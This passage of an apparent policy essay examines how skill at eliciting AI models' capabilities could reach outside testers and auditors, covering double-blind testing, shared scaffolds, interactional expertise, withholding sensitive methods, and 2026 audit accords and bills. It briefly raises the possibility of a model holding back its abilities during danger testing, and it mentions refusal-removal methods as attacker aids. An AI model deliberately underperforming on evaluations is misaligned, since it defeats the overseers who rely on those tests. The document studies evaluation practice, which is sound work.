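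Some proposals for fairer testing would make it harder for elicitation skill to reach outside testers. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, say that testing should ideally be double-blind. The tester wouldn't have direct access to the model's parameters, and the developer wouldn't know which tests the tester ran. The second condition keeps the developer from preparing its model for the test, but it also keeps the developer's staff from seeing transcripts in which they might spot a mistake. Song and colleagues don't discuss this conflict. One possible way to get most of both benefits would be to let the developer check the tester's scaffold on practice tasks and keep the real tasks secret.

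Deadlines also limit how much testers can ask developers. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI took a day to answer each question about the model, Apollo could have asked perhaps two and still had time to use the answers. Early access matters partly because it leaves time for questions. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI assess new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). How much CAISI learns about elicitation from this access will depend on who its staff can talk to and for how long.

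### Code, and practice without a teacher

Shared code carries concealed knowledge, since it contains every setting the developer might have left out of an article. It can also carry unrecognized knowledge, because it includes details whose importance the developer never noticed. But it doesn't show why the developer made each choice or when a user should change it.

METR ran Claude Code and Codex without the developers' staff and found no clear gain over its own scaffolds. ARC Prize gained far more from the two OpenAI settings, but those came with a published explanation of the problems they fixed. Code is probably most useful when the user also knows what problem it solves.

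The AI Security Institute has called for common tools, shared norms and "spaces to responsibly exchange best practices and empirical results" among people who work on AI safety, security and capabilities. The software it released in June 2026 provides some of the tools, but the norms and spaces still depend on people meeting.

An outsider can also practise on publicly available models. She can't learn a developer's secrets this way, but she can discover much of what an expert would have pointed out, as the Perth physicists may have done with sapphire. Strands Agents and Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score on the puzzle games with their own scaffolds, though their engineers already knew how to build software for agents.

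Practice did much less for the beginners in the Boston laboratory trial, where the heaviest users of AI did no better at the cell task than the lightest. Feedback may explain part of the difference. A benchmark returns a score within hours, so an engineer can see whether a change helped. A beginner who got a mediocre answer from a chatbot had no score from which to learn that a better question would have produced a better answer. Tasks that a computer can grade are therefore a better starting point for people learning elicitation on their own.

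Public models are also imperfect for practicing tests of dangerous capabilities, because they refuse some requests and can be fine-tuned only in limited ways. Someone could become excellent at getting models to solve puzzles and still have no experience with the methods that matter most when a model is hiding an ability.

### Fluent but unpractised

Many people who commission or review AI tests have never elicited a model's capabilities themselves. The best of them have what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work. People acquire it by talking at length with those who do the work, whose ability Collins and Evans call contributory expertise.

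Collins tested his own fluency in gravitational-wave physics in 2006, after decades of conversation with physicists in the field. One of the field's physicists wrote seven questions, and Collins and another physicist each answered them. Nine researchers then read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The test didn't cover building a detector, and Collins didn't claim he could build one.

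Interactional expertise is hard to acquire because it requires long contact with people who use the field's language to discuss real problems. Memorising a glossary isn't enough, just as a dictionary isn't enough to learn French. Interactional expertise therefore resembles uncognizable knowledge, such as the command of one's own language.

Whether it is enough for a tester depends on her task. An auditor reviewing a developer's evidence could do a good deal with it. She could ask whether the scaffold kept the model's reasoning, how many setups the team tried, whether the scores were still rising when they stopped, and who read the failed transcripts, and she would notice an evasive answer. Someone with only a checklist could ask the same questions but would have trouble with a reply the checklist didn't cover.

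Fluency isn't enough to raise a score. Two laser laboratories tried to learn from someone who had every detail but had never built a working laser, and both failed. A fluent reviewer may know that scaffolds often cut files short and still miss it in a particular transcript, because she has never spent a week being misled by a truncated file. If the developer's staff have missed something, talking to them won't reveal it. An institute needs at least some people who can take the model and get a higher score themselves. Its managers and report writers could rely on fluency if they keep talking to those people.

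### Reasons to withhold

Developers compete, so a company that has found a better way to run long tasks would rather sell it than publish it. Competition also motivated the laser scientists who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Developers also have reason to be careful with their most useful elicitation advice because it may describe how they trained the model.

Security gives both companies and governments a reason to withhold testing knowledge. Song and colleagues say that outside auditors need infrastructure that protects intellectual property and prevents theft of the model, and that researchers still have to determine what level of access is appropriate for which tests. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its own framework for vetting frontier models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*,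 reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The decision kept the government's testing knowledge from outside testers who weren't part of that group. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

The third reason is that a method that brings out a dangerous ability for a tester will also bring it out for an attacker. This problem is specific to elicitation; a laser builder who gave away the position of a capacitor risked only losing a race. Song and colleagues encourage developers and countries to warn one another when a new system poses a global risk of misuse, but they note that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

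The argument for withholding elicitation methods is strong for some methods and weak for others. Instructions for removing a particular model's refusals help an attacker directly, and a tester could often get the same result by asking the developer for a version that doesn't refuse. General advice, such as keeping the model's reasoning between turns, already appears in documentation for programmers. Withholding it would do little to stop attackers, who have time to search and need only one success, but a tester with three days might never find it. Advice on sorting failed runs looks even safer to publish, because it mostly concerns measurement mistakes.

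The obvious compromise for methods too dangerous to publish is to share them privately among vetted testers. Testers outside the group would then have the same problem as scientists in the Soviet program, who couldn't ask for help from colleagues they didn't know existed. There would also be fewer readers who might find an error in a method. It would help if the group published what kinds of methods it had and how much they raised scores on harmless tasks. An outsider could then see that her own score was suspiciously low and know whom to ask.

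### What a new model makes obsolete

The pork fat that Braginsky's group recommended in 1985 still worked at Caltech in 2003, because sapphire hadn't changed. A nuclear weapons designer could spend five years learning the job and expect to use the skill for decades. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2, in November, so an elicitor who spent two months learning to work with Astra would have finished just as GPT-6.2 came out.

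The part of her skill that would go out of date first is exact wording, which the red-teamers found could stop working overnight. Knowledge of how a company trains its models lasts longer. The two settings that OpenAI identified for GPT-5.6 Sol also made a large difference to Astra and GPT-6.2, so knowing about them was useful for three models in a row. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also did far worse in the standard setup, which suggests that some of this knowledge applies across companies.

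Skill at diagnosis probably lasts longest, because it doesn't depend on which model made the mistake. It includes tracing a wrong conclusion back to a truncated file, rerunning tasks without the repair, and being suspicious when a strong model fails an easy task. Subject expertise also lasts, since viruses and computer networks change more slowly than the models. No study has measured how long any of these skills last, so the ranking is an inference.

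How quickly elicitation skill goes out of date matters for hiring. Suppose that half of a former employee's advantage is general and half is specific to her old company's current model, and that each new model halves the specific part. After *n* new models, she keeps a share of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ. After three, which could take as little as six months, she would still have 56% of her original advantage. If only a tenth of it was general, she would have 21%. These proportions are invented, but how much of the advantage is general is what an institute most needs to know before it pays a premium for recent experience.

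An institute could test how quickly elicitation skill goes out of date at fairly low cost. It could give the same new model and the same budget to former employees who left a developer at different times, and to elicitors who had never worked there. If people who left two years ago did as well as those who left last month, their advantage over the outsiders would be general. If they did no better than the outsiders, the institute would do better to arrange repeated short visits than to make one expensive hire, because each visit would refresh the knowledge.

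New models can also make an elicitation skill unnecessary. The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments could help forecast future capabilities, since what takes an elaborate setup today may show where models are heading. If the forecast is right, a later model will do by default what an earlier one did only with skilled elicitation. The skill will still have revealed the ability early, which may be the warning a safety tester wants.

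### When the product supplies the skill

OpenAI's mathematics results suggest that some tasks now need little elicitation skill. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, without breaking the proofs into steps or coaching the model through them.

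Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and readers or a computer can check a proof. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid has to build the task first, and the model may have to deal with broken tools. People who work at OpenAI also supplied the prompts and whatever software ran the model, so a single short prompt can depend on a great deal of skill that went into preparing both.

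The results also don't show how large the elicitation gap is. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Perhaps the other 3,600 or so were beyond it, or perhaps it would have solved several hundred more with a second attempt, a hint about notation or a larger budget. OpenAI didn't need to find out, because its purpose was to produce mathematics, but in a test for dangerous capabilities those remaining problems would be the ones that mattered.

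Software products already do much of an elicitor's routine work. Codex manages a model's memory automatically, software can improve prompts, and Astra built some of its own tools. A beginner with these products would probably get better results than an expert from 2024 who had only a bare model and a command line. Many of the skills in METR's 2024 guidelines, such as getting the length of a summary right, are becoming software settings.

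An attacker can buy these products too, so a danger test should draw out at least as much capability as they do. But a tester should check the products' default settings, because developers tune them for customers who want working code and can answer questions, and a danger test may not involve a user like that.

Some elicitation work looks hard to turn into tools or instructions for outside testers. Somebody has to decide which danger to test for, how much an attacker would spend, whether a failure reflects a real limit in the model, and when to stop looking. A model could help with each of these decisions, and testers will be more tempted to let it decide as models improve. But if the model might be holding back, a tester can't rely on it to tell her whether she has fully elicited its own abilities.

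### What the new rules would open

Several new rules will put outsiders in contact with developers, though none was written to pass on elicitation skill. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

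A contract mainly lets an external auditor talk with a company's staff and, if the company agrees, watch them work. But the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is about monitoring model safety and describes controls meant to keep models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could check such controls without ever trying to raise a capability score. Then interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a skill without being able to practise it, might be enough, and the companies' elicitation skill would not reach the auditor.

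The deadline also leaves little time to build a profession. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the third-party audits in a blueprint for federal regulation rely on methods that don't yet exist. Audit firms that need experienced people within weeks will probably look to the developers' former staff, so the accord may also bring elicitation skill to outside testers through hiring. The firms would then have to show that their auditors are independent of the companies that trained them.

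Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They would give the same outsiders repeated contact with a company, which helped the laser builders more than a single visit did. An auditor could learn which of last year's questions turned out to matter. But if models keep changing every few months, annual visits would teach the auditor more about the company's habits than about any one model.

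The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office published the outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

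Evaluators who worked in a developer's offices could pick up ostensive and unrecognized knowledge that an auditor would miss by asking questions, and they could keep it up to date as new models arrived. An evaluator who sat among the engineers running the company's own tests would learn something every day, but one who received finished reports in a separate secure room would learn little more than an outside auditor does. Staff might also say less in front of a government evaluator who could help block a model's release, as Soviet scientists said less when a mistake could bring punishment.

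The bill is only a draft, and Hashim and colleagues consider its timing the biggest problem because most measures would start 18 months after it passed. If OpenAI kept releasing a model every two months, as it did in the autumn of 2026, it would release about nine in that time. The evaluators could use the wait to practise on public models, and to learn from former insiders if the government is willing to hire such people.
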